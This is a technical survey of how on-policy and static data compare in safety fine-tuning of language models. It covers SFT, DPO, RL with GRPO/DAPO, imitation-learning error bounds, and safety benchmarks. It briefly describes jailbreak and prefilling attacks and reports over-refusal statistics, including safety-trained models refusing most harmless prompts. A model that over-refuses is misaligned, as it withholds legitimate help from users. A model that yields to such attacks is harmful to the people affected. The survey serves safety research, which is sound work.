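# On-policy versus static expert data in safety fine-tuning of language models

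## Safety fine-tuning and what makes its data on-policy

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and it overlaps with the training that turns the model into an assistant. The data consists of requests, answers, often written-out reasoning, and some signal of which answers are good.

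Researchers disagree about where the text used in safety fine-tuning should come from. Many methods rely on a fixed set of examples that people or a stronger model wrote in advance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that such examples differ from what a model writes when it is under attack, so the model gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. They prefer to sample the training text from the model itself during training. Such text is usually called "on-policy", a term from reinforcement learning that now covers several different arrangements.

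### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and draws one token according to those probabilities. That token joins the text and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each token, as in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026):

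$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\theta$ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's earlier tokens. The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines, in reinforcement learning, as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. At the token level, a language model's action is the next token, and its state is the prompt plus whatever it has already written, also called the *prefix*.

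Each token the model samples becomes part of the prefix for the next one, so the model's own output partly determines its later input. If it happens to open its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure, first you need", it then has to continue from those words.

A reasoning model writes reasoning $z$ before its answer. It samples $z$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ and then the answer from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)$, both token by token. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, which gives the model more opportunity both to reason its way to harmful output and to correct itself. *Recovery* means that the model reaches a safe final answer after its reasoning or answer has already become unsafe.

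### Three ways to train on safety data

The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the tokens in given example texts. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as a sum over all examples and all positions. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of prompts and example answers:

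$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The example's next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

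The most important term for the dispute is $y_{<t}$, the *example's* text up to position $t$. SFT conditions every prediction on this text, even when the model would have written something different on its own.

Another approach uses preference pairs. Each prompt comes with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$; for a harmful request the chosen one might be a refusal and the rejected one a helpful set of instructions. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It tracks how far training has shifted the log-probability of each answer,

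$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss that Lambert derives compares the two shifts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. At the start both shifts are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between the shifts, and it falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Lambert warns that in practice the probabilities of both answers often drop, the rejected one further, and that nobody is quite sure which other answers become more likely as a result. This is slightly worrying in a safety method.

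In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies prompts and a scoring rule but no answers. The model writes *rollouts*, each consisting of reasoning and an answer, and training makes the ones that score highly more probable. Under a typical rule, used by Zhang and colleagues, a rollout scores 1 if the prompt is harmful and the answer is safe, or if the prompt is harmless and the answer is safe and not a refusal. Otherwise it scores 0. Because the score depends only on the final answer, a rollout whose reasoning goes badly wrong and then recovers scores the same as one whose reasoning never went wrong.

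### Turning scores into a push

A score of 1 carries little information by itself. If the model always scores 1 on some prompt, there is nothing to change. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, therefore samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. *DAPO* (2025), a later variant that several safety papers adopt, keeps the same formula for what RL calls the *advantage*:

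$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the average score in its group, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts for one jailbreak prompt, and 4 of them end safely and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each safe rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each unsafe one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Apart from rounding, the 16 advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout had been safe, its advantage would have been +3.87, so training reinforces a safe rollout more strongly when safe rollouts are rare.

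(The exact figures depend on a convention. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 inside the standard deviation, as some software does by default, gives +1.68 and -0.56. Whether failures score 0 or -1 makes no difference, because the formula rescales the scores anyway.)

If all 16 rollouts score the same, every numerator is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This happens both with prompts the model always handles safely and with attacks that always succeed. The first case becomes more common as the model gets safer. If a model answers a prompt safely 95% of the time, about 44% of its groups of 16 will be all safe; at 99%, about 85% will be. *DAPO* discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In its experiments on competition mathematics, this was the last of several additions and raised the score from 42 to 50.

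The advantage then applies to every token in the rollout, including the reasoning. Because the model may have changed slightly since it generated the rollout, training also tracks the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that sampled it. Once that ratio leaves a set range, that batch stops moving the token's probability further in that direction. The range in *DAPO*, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is 0.8 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 at sampling time can rise to 0.0128 before the batch stops increasing it.

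### KL divergence

Many methods also need to measure how far one probability distribution lies from another. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. Let $q$ be a target distribution over next tokens, often from a teacher model, and let $p_\theta$ be the model in training (the student), both at the same prefix $s$. Then

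$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a q(a \mid s) \log \frac{q(a \mid s)}{p_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}$$

*AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) describes forward KL as teacher-weighted and reverse KL as student-weighted. If the teacher gives a refusing token and a complying token 50% each, while the student gives them 1% and 99%, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. Forward KL is larger because it weights the mismatch on refusal by the teacher's 50%, whereas reverse KL weights it by the student's 1%. Reverse KL is large in the opposite case, when the student puts weight on a token that the teacher gives low probability.

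RL methods often subtract a reverse-KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point, although *DAPO* drops the penalty and Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. In *on-policy self-distillation*, KL is the training signal. The model writes a rollout, and at every token the loss pulls it towards a copy of itself that receives extra instructions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats the direction of KL and the source of the prefixes it applies to as separate choices, so a method can combine either direction with either source.

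### Attacks, refusals and the benchmarks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model answers it when it would have refused the plain version. One example in *Self-ReSET* presents a request for a way to fool a breathalyzer as an intellectual puzzle. In *prefilling*, the attacker writes the start of the model's output, and the model has to continue from there. Trainers also use prefilling to deliberately put the model in a bad position.

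Nobody can read every rollout, so a separate classifier called a *guard model* labels the text as safe or unsafe. Some guards label a finished answer, while streaming guards give a label at every token.

Two familiar side effects of safety training are *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, and the *safety tax*, the loss of reasoning or other abilities. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports both in a comparison where the small model Qwen3-0.6B was trained on immediate refusals with stock "thinking" text attached. Harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 68% to 44%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5% to 84%, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 45% to 41%.

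Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- HarmBench measures how a model responds to 400 harmful text requests in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation.
- StrongReject measures whether a model turns down plainly malicious requests that call for specific, usable harmful information.
- WildJailbreak measures resistance to adversarial prompts that disguise harmful intent.
- XSTest measures over-refusal, using harmless prompts that look as if they might be dangerous.

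Papers score these tests in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of *safe* answers, so higher is better, while Lee and colleagues and Fu and colleagues report the percentage of *harmful* answers, so lower is better. XSTest results vary in the same way, since one paper reports compliance and another reports refusals, so 98.8% compliance in the first is equivalent to a refusal rate of about 1% in the second.

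Subtracting a reported safety rate from 100 gives a harmfulness rate, but this only partly makes results comparable across papers. For the unmodified Qwen3-8B on HarmBench, Zhang and colleagues report 63.3% safe, which implies 36.7% harmful, close to the 35.1% that Lee and colleagues report. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first paper's figure implies 69.9% harmful, while the second reports 52.3%. Both papers used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. One averaged over four responses and the other used a single response, but that seems unlikely to explain the 17.6-point gap on its own. Comparisons between methods within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons across papers.

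### Four questions behind one word

Under Song and Zheng's strict definition, data collection is on-policy when the current student generates the training prefixes. Prefixes from a teacher, a reference text or an earlier version of the student are off-policy. They distinguish off-policy data from *offline* learning, which means learning from a fixed collection.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), a paper about training AI agents, separates the source of the interaction so far from the source of the opening tokens of the current action. This gives four combinations instead of the usual two categories, on-policy and off-policy. Safety fine-tuning needs a slightly longer list of distinctions: who supplies the prompts, who wrote the prefix, who wrote or scored the continuation, and how old the sampling model is.

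The developer nearly always supplies the prompts from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues train on 3,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Fu and colleagues take the prompts for their self-distillation method, OPSA, from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset. In ordinary single-turn training, the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Data can therefore be fully on-policy in the usual sense and still include no examples of an attack that is missing from the list.

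Whether data counts as on-policy depends on where the prefix came from. The current model can write every new token in a rollout and still be continuing text it didn't write. For example, RECAP, an RL method, starts some rollouts from flawed reasoning that the developers generated beforehand. Song and Zheng state explicitly that a new student action after a replayed teacher history does not make the history student-generated. The model's share of the prefix does grow during a rollout. If the supplied opening is 500 tokens long, the model has written most of the prefix after 2,000 new tokens, though it is still continuing from an opening it might never have produced itself.

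Whether a text is on-policy also depends on the model being trained. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt RECAP for comparison, they took the flawed openings from one 7-billion-parameter model and applied the method to three models. For two of them, the openings came from a different model. For the third, they came from its own starting version, except that the over-refusing openings on harmless prompts came from a fine-tuned version of that starting model.

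Methods also differ in who writes the continuation and who or what judges it, though neither changes where the prefixes came from. In SFT on demonstrations, whoever wrote the example also supplied the judgment, because each token they wrote is treated as the correct next token. In RL, the model writes the continuation and a guard or other checker scores the result. In self-distillation, the model writes it and the instructed copy scores each token.

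The term "on-policy" is used most loosely for preference pairs. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Tülu 3 wanted "on-policy" preference data, meaning that *some* of the answers came from the model being fine-tuned and the rest came from other models. For the later Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, all the answers came from other models, with the chosen ones from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

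Age is the least clear-cut of the four, because an RL system seldom alternates strictly between one round of sampling and one update. The *DAPO* experiments sample 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts and then make 16 updates on them, so the last update trains on text from a model 15 updates old. Lambert describes two to four updates per batch, or more, as typical. With one update per batch, the sampling model and the trained model are in theory the same, but the generation and training software can still assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

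There is no agreed cut-off for how old data can be before it counts as off-policy. *Li²SAO* (2026) counts a token as off-policy only when the model that wrote it is more than one version behind. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes a set-up that accepts data up to $k$ versions behind, where $k$ is adjustable. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16, which meant training on older rollouts. The effect of age also depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues trained a student on mathematics problems with a teacher's token-level feedback. They found that reverse KL did better than forward KL on fresh rollouts, but its performance fell faster as the rollouts aged, until forward KL did better. Reweighting old samples by a probability ratio can partly correct for tokens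 the current model would now choose differently, but it cannot supply the prefixes that the model would now reach.

A workable definition is that training data is on-policy when its prefixes come from the model being trained, at or near its current parameters. Data is static when it was fixed before training started, no matter who wrote it. The answers to the four questions for each of the main methods are as follows.

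| Method | Prompts | Who wrote the prefix | Who wrote and who judged the continuation | Age of the prefix's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on SafeChain or STAR-1 | Fixed list | A larger model | The larger model wrote it; a filter judged it before training | Not applicable: a different model |
| ThinkSafe, from Lee and colleagues | Fixed list | A frozen copy of the model, under an added instruction for harmful prompts | The same copy wrote it; a guard filtered it | Fixed at the start of training |
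| RECAP | Fixed list | The developers' chosen generator for the opening, then the current model | The current model writes; a reward judges | Opening fixed before training |
| DAPO on safety prompts | Fixed list | The current model | The current model writes; a reward judges | A few updates (up to 15 in the original experiments) |
| Self-ReSET, from Zhang and colleagues | Fixed list | A recent version for the opening, then the current model | The current model writes; a guard-based reward judges | A few training steps for the opening |
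| OPSA, from Fu and colleagues | Fixed list | The current model | The current model writes; an instructed frozen copy scores each token | Current or nearly so |

### Hard cases

Some safety data is sampled once, before training, from a frozen copy of the model. In ThinkSafe, the copy writes all the answers, a guard removes the unsafe ones, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest with ordinary SFT. The copy and the model are identical at the first update, but the model then changes while the dataset stays fixed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the data becomes "increasingly off-policy" as fine-tuning proceeds, and regard it as an approximation to on-policy training that takes less compute. Fu and colleagues call it off-policy. The four questions show why both descriptions sound reasonable, because the data comes from the model itself but from before fine-tuning. By the definition above,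 the data is static.

The effect of the data's age depends on how far training moves the model, and a light fine-tune may not move it much. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, a substantial share of tokens still passed the paper's test for being on-policy even at 16 updates per batch. The guard's filter may matter more than the data's age. It discards every answer that ended badly, and with those answers most of the unsafe prefixes the model had written, so the remaining data is the model's own text with its failures removed.

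The added instruction makes it harder to say whether the data is on-policy. For harmful prompts, ThinkSafe gives its frozen copy of the model the request preceded by a line saying, in effect, that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. Training then removes the line and teaches the model to produce the same answer without it. The text was generated with the model's own parameters, but a policy gives probabilities *conditional on the text so far*, and the added line is there to change those probabilities, sometimes drastically. The prefixes therefore come from the model as it behaves after a warning that it won't receive in use.

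In Lee and colleagues' theory, the distribution $r$ over guard-approved answers that is closest to the original model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the model's own distribution with the rejected answers removed. An instruction used to generate the answers and then removed leaves this distribution unchanged only if it multiplies the probability of every approved answer by the same factor. If it favours curt refusals over thoughtful ones, for example, the target shifts, and they bound the shift by how much the factor varies across answers. Text written under a removed instruction is therefore off-policy even at the start of training, although the model wrote it.

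OPSA also uses an instruction that is later removed, but its data is on-policy. The student generates its rollouts from the bare prompt, and only the copy that scores them receives the instruction. If the student received the instruction while generating, the prefixes would no longer be on-policy.

Self-ReSET monitors the model's rollouts with a streaming guard, cuts the reasoning where it first turns unsafe, and stores the opening in a buffer so that later rollouts can start from it. The buffer holds at most 256 openings and drops the oldest when full. Each training step uses 64 prompts, taken from the buffer first and from the ordinary list only when the buffer is empty. Rollouts that began from a stored opening never add new ones. The fallback to the ordinary list implies that drawing an opening removes it from the buffer. If so, a full buffer empties in four steps, and no opening gets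 much older than that.

These openings are stale under the strict definition as soon as the model takes another update, even though everything the model writes after them is fresh. If each step produces one new version, about three quarters of a full buffer would count as off-policy under the one-version rule from *Li²SAO* by the time the model uses it. A cap of four versions would admit all of it. The phrase "at or near its current parameters" also covers the buffer, which seems right because a lag of four steps is very different from using a dataset frozen before training began, though what counts as "near" is still a judgement.

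## The argument that fixed data leaves the model's own mistakes uncovered

The case for sampling training prefixes from the current model has four premises:

- A fixed dataset contains few of the prefixes that the model produces in use.
- Training on that dataset gives little control over what the model does after the missing prefixes.
- One error leads to prefixes where further errors are more likely.
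- The set of likely errors shifts as training changes the model.

Zhang and colleagues make the safety version of this argument, objecting that static examples cover only a narrow part of a changing set of failures. The argument is older than large language models and comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. Its best-known form there is a pair of bounds on how much worse than the expert the learner can do.

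### Copying the expert, and asking the expert for corrections

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies a learner that makes $T$ decisions in a row, each of which affects the state it faces next. The learner trains on states that the expert visited. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert in the states that the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all $T$ steps. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1.

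Now let the learner act alone, and suppose for simplicity that the expert never acts at random. Until their first disagreement, the learner visits exactly the states that the expert would have visited, so the chance that this disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the learner may be in states that the training data never showed, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. Counting step $t$ itself, there are $T-t+1$ of those:

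$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

Ross and colleagues credit this bound to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell, and cite examples where errors do accumulate at this rate. In one of them, a slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. With $T = 2{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a predictor that is always given the correct previous output makes 2 mistakes on average. By the formula they quote, one given its own previous output makes about 755.

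The bound is still in use. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic worst case for student models that learn to reason from a teacher's prefixes and must then continue from their own.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert and train a first learner to copy them.
2. Let the current learner act, and record the states it visits.
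3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to everything collected so far.
5. Train the next learner on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the learner that does best on validation data.

(In the general version the expert makes some of the decisions in step 2, with a share that shrinks towards zero. Ross and colleagues report that letting the learner take over completely after the first round often works best.)

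To see why this helps, imagine that the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up all $T$ steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon'$$

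where $\epsilon'$ is the rate of disagreement on the states that the *learner* visits. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. With $T = 2{,}000$, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and $u = 5$, this bound is 0.1, while the bound for plain copying is 40. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

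The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are different quantities. A learner might find it much harder to agree with the expert on the states it reaches itself than on the states the expert reaches. DAgger's guarantee is therefore relative to the best single policy for all the states it has collected. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and a loss that is bounded and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A transformer's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem is useful as a guide for language models but doesn't strictly guarantee the result.

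DAgger also keeps the states visited by every earlier learner, so only the newest batch in its dataset is on-policy by the definition in the previous section.

### The compounding calculation

The same worry often appears as a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that at every token the model has a 0.1% chance of leaving familiar text. The chance that a 2,000-token chain of reasoning leaves it at some point is then

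$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

or about 86%. The chance passes one half after about 693 tokens. It is also very sensitive to the error rate, since 0.01% per token gives only 18% over the same length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for the length of task that a model can complete in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They explicitly assume that every step has the same chance of error, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects itself.

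Both assumptions strongly affect the result. A rate of 0.1% per token means an average of two departures per 2,000-token chain. Most chains might have one or two departures, or one chain in ten might have twenty and the rest none, in which case 10% of chains leave familiar text, not 86%. If the model can also correct itself, with a 1% chance per token of returning to familiar text, it still leaves at some point in 86% of chains, but in the long run it spends only about 9% of its tokens outside. For safety, the state at the end of the chain matters more than whether the model ever left familiar text, and unfamiliar text is not necessarily harmful.

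### Do language models drift on their own text?

No dataset, on-policy data included, covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible prefixes. The coverage premise is more useful as a claim about the prefixes a model typically produces, and the evidence supports that version. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from its outputs. On competition mathematics problems, the distributions of answer length differed by at least 30% in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 100%. The frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points. The student's text therefore remained quite unlike its teacher's, even after training on the teacher's outputs. However, their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points, so most of that mismatch seems to have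 been harmless.

In language modelling, the problem of what happens after uncovered prefixes is called *exposure bias*. A model trains on prefixes from real text, then has to continue from its own. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this by giving a model trained on Wikipedia either real prefixes or prefixes it had written, and comparing the continuations. If errors accumulate, the real prefixes should lead to much better continuations, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

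He, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between what a model wrote after its own prefixes and what it wrote after real ones. Automatic scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1% or less, and human raters found a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text. None of these gaps clearly grew as prefixes went from 20 to 60 tokens, and the automatic scores were similar at 100. Shuffling the words of a real prefix did more damage, lowering one quality score by 6–10%, but the damage faded as the model wrote on, an effect they call self-recovery. They also trained a 4-layer model on the output of a 16-layer one. The small model was a poor copy, but its next-word predictions were only about 1–3% further from the large model's after its own prefixes than after prefixes the large model wrote.

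This is decent evidence against automatic drift, but it doesn't carry over well to safety. The prefixes were short and the models small by current standards. More importantly, a model passes the test by returning to fluent, ordinary text, so one that starts explaining how to make a weapon and fluently finishes the explanation would pass. Its training data may well contain many texts that start such an explanation and complete it, so the kind of recovery He, Zhang and colleagues tested for could even work against reaching a safe answer.

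(Later work measures exposure bias more directly. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a score called excess accumulated error, which adds up a student's divergence from its teacher along the student's own text and compares the total with the sum expected if every prefix had come from the teacher. The percentage by which the first exceeds the second is the cost of the student's own history.)

The best test of the premise that errors lead to more errors is by Sinha and colleagues. They gave models a dictionary that paired each word with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. To separate the effect of past errors from that of a long context, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

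The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Larger models did better with long, correct histories, but errors in the history still hurt performance, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. Alternatively, the models may have benefited because the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. The second explanation would give little reassurance about safety, because a model that goes wrong halfway through a single chain of reasoning still has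 all of that reasoning in its prefix.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in conversation. Its own experiments tested the same range of Qwen3 models on an easier task, keeping a written counter that goes up by one at each step. The models maintained the counter correctly, though they had failed to maintain the running total.

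There is less evidence on how fast a model's errors shift during training. Over a few updates the shift may be small, since many tokens in slightly old rollouts are still effectively on-policy, as the previous section described. Over a whole training run it can hardly be small if the training works. If a model goes from failing on 60% of attacks to failing on 5%, at least eleven in twelve of the attacks that succeeded at the start no longer do. A set of failures collected before training would consist mostly of response openings that the model no longer writes. They can still be useful, because the model might answer badly if forced to continue from one of them.

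### When fixed demonstrations are enough

The most serious theoretical challenge came from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given and works out how much damage it could do. Foster and colleagues ask instead how large the error will be after training on $n$ demonstrations with log loss, the loss that SFT uses. For an expert that never acts at random, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

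$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward that a sequence can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The length $T$ doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 3,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.047, whether the demonstrations run to 200 tokens or 20,000. (The space of policies that a real language model can express is far larger, so the number is only an illustration.)

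The central step of the proof is that the chance of the learner and the expert disagreeing somewhere in a sequence is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. A learner that reproduces almost all of the expert's whole sequences will therefore rarely depart from the expert's behavior when it acts alone. Training with log loss encourages this, because the loss summed over the tokens of a text is the negative log-probability of the whole text.

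The compounding calculation is still correct, but its 0.1% error rate is no longer fixed for a given model, because longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. Under the theorem's conditions, the error per token is roughly inversely proportional to the demonstration's length.

Those conditions are substantial. The learner must be able to represent the expert, a property called *realizability*. The range of the total reward must not grow with length, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step has separate parameters, DAgger keeps its advantage.

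When the expert's actions are random, as a language model's are when it samples, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. If every step also carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. This lower bound applies to interactive methods too, so asking the expert for corrections doesn't avoid it in general.

Foster and colleagues found that the gap between learner and expert did not grow with task length in experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The exception was their most language-like task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, where longer sequences made the learner worse. They attribute this to the expert becoming more complex, and so harder to represent, as sequences lengthen.

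### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Much of the later theory is about what happens when realizability fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even if the learner's class contains a policy very close to the target, next-token prediction can then settle on one that is farther from the target by a factor of order $T$, the sequence length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments where the learner sees less than the expert. As the task grew from 50 to 450 steps, the performance of plain copying fell sharply, while DAgger's fell less.

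This only partly supports the case for on-policy data. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective built from a sum of per-token losses, including the objectives that interactive methods use, has the same worst-case factor, so changing where the prefixes come from doesn't remove it.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues tested the role of realizability on language models. They trained a model with RL, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model, which guarantees that the student can represent the teacher. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the teacher's fixed outputs matched the teacher. On-policy distillation, where the student generates the text and the teacher scores its tokens, was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. When the demonstrations came from a source the student could not match, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp,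 SFT fell well short.

They also prove that fixed demonstrations can fail in this second case without any compounding, even if the whole answer counts as one step. Suppose a teacher nearly always solves a problem with a method the student can't use, and only once in a thousand answers uses one that the student can. The student then needs on the order of a thousand times more demonstrations to learn the method it can use. An on-policy student tries methods it can use from the start, and the teacher only has to score its attempts.

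Foster and colleagues give a two-step example that is closer to recovering from a mistake. The expert's first move is very complicated, but a simple second move can repair any mistake in it. A learner with only fixed demonstrations has to master the complicated move, while one that can ask for corrections can get it wrong and learn the repair in just a few episodes. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it describes a model that can't reproduce an expert's careful safety reasoning and could still learn to notice, even late, that it should stop.

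Interaction may not be enough even here. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), small networks learned from a larger expert network. Combining interaction with feedback on how good each action was worked better than interaction that showed only the expert's choices, and better than the same feedback on fixed data.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, attribute the advantage of on-policy data to noisy teachers instead. They assume that the demonstrator departs from a good expert's behavior with probability $\eta$ at each step, and that the learner should match the clean expert. The number of fixed demonstrations needed then grows by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. At 2,000 steps, this factor is about 7 if $\eta$ is 0.1% and about 550 million if $\eta$ is 1%. When the noisy expert labels the states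 the learner reaches, the requirement grows only with the square of $T$. That is still a factor of four million at 2,000 steps, so the guarantee for on-policy data is better only when the demonstrations are noisy enough.

The two 2026 accounts disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when teacher and student share an architecture, a case that matters in practice. Sriraman and colleagues start from reports that it does and suggest noise as the reason. Zhang, Gai and colleagues ran such comparisons and found no advantage. They could both be right if the teachers differed in how noisy they were, but neither paper settles the question.

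Safety datasets such as SafeChain and STAR-1 contain reasoning from larger models, and the students trained on them often have 8 billion parameters or fewer. These students probably can't fully copy their teachers, which weakens the case for fixed expert data whether or not errors compound. A model should find it much easier to represent safe answers it wrote itself, so under the same theory, static data of that kind should work considerably better.

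### Safety training has no expert to ask

DAgger needs an expert that can respond in any state, and some tasks have one. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), a model searches for documents over several steps, and the dataset lists the correct ones. A program can therefore act as the expert and label every state, including those the model reached by picking a wrong document.

Safety fine-tuning has no comparable expert that can supply the right next token after every prefix the model writes. A person would have to do this for each one, including prefixes such as a half-written plan for fooling a breathalyzer. A batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the size used in the *DAPO* experiments, contains about 16 million prefixes if each rollout is 2,000 tokens long.

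RL replaces the expert's labels with a score for the final answer, so a rollout that ends badly has a total loss of 1, no matter how early it went wrong. The expected loss from plain copying is then at most $T\epsilon$, with no quadratic term. The factor $u$ remains, but it is now the most that one bad token can raise the chance of an unsafe ending when a competent continuation follows. With 2,000 tokens and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound for copying is 0.2. If a competent continuation recovers from any bad token 95% of the time, $u$ is at most 0.05 and the interactive bound is 0.01, provided that the learner disagrees with the expert no more often on its own prefixes. For safety, the classical argument therefore depends little on the $T^2$ term and mainly on whether recovery is possible and whether the model can learn it.

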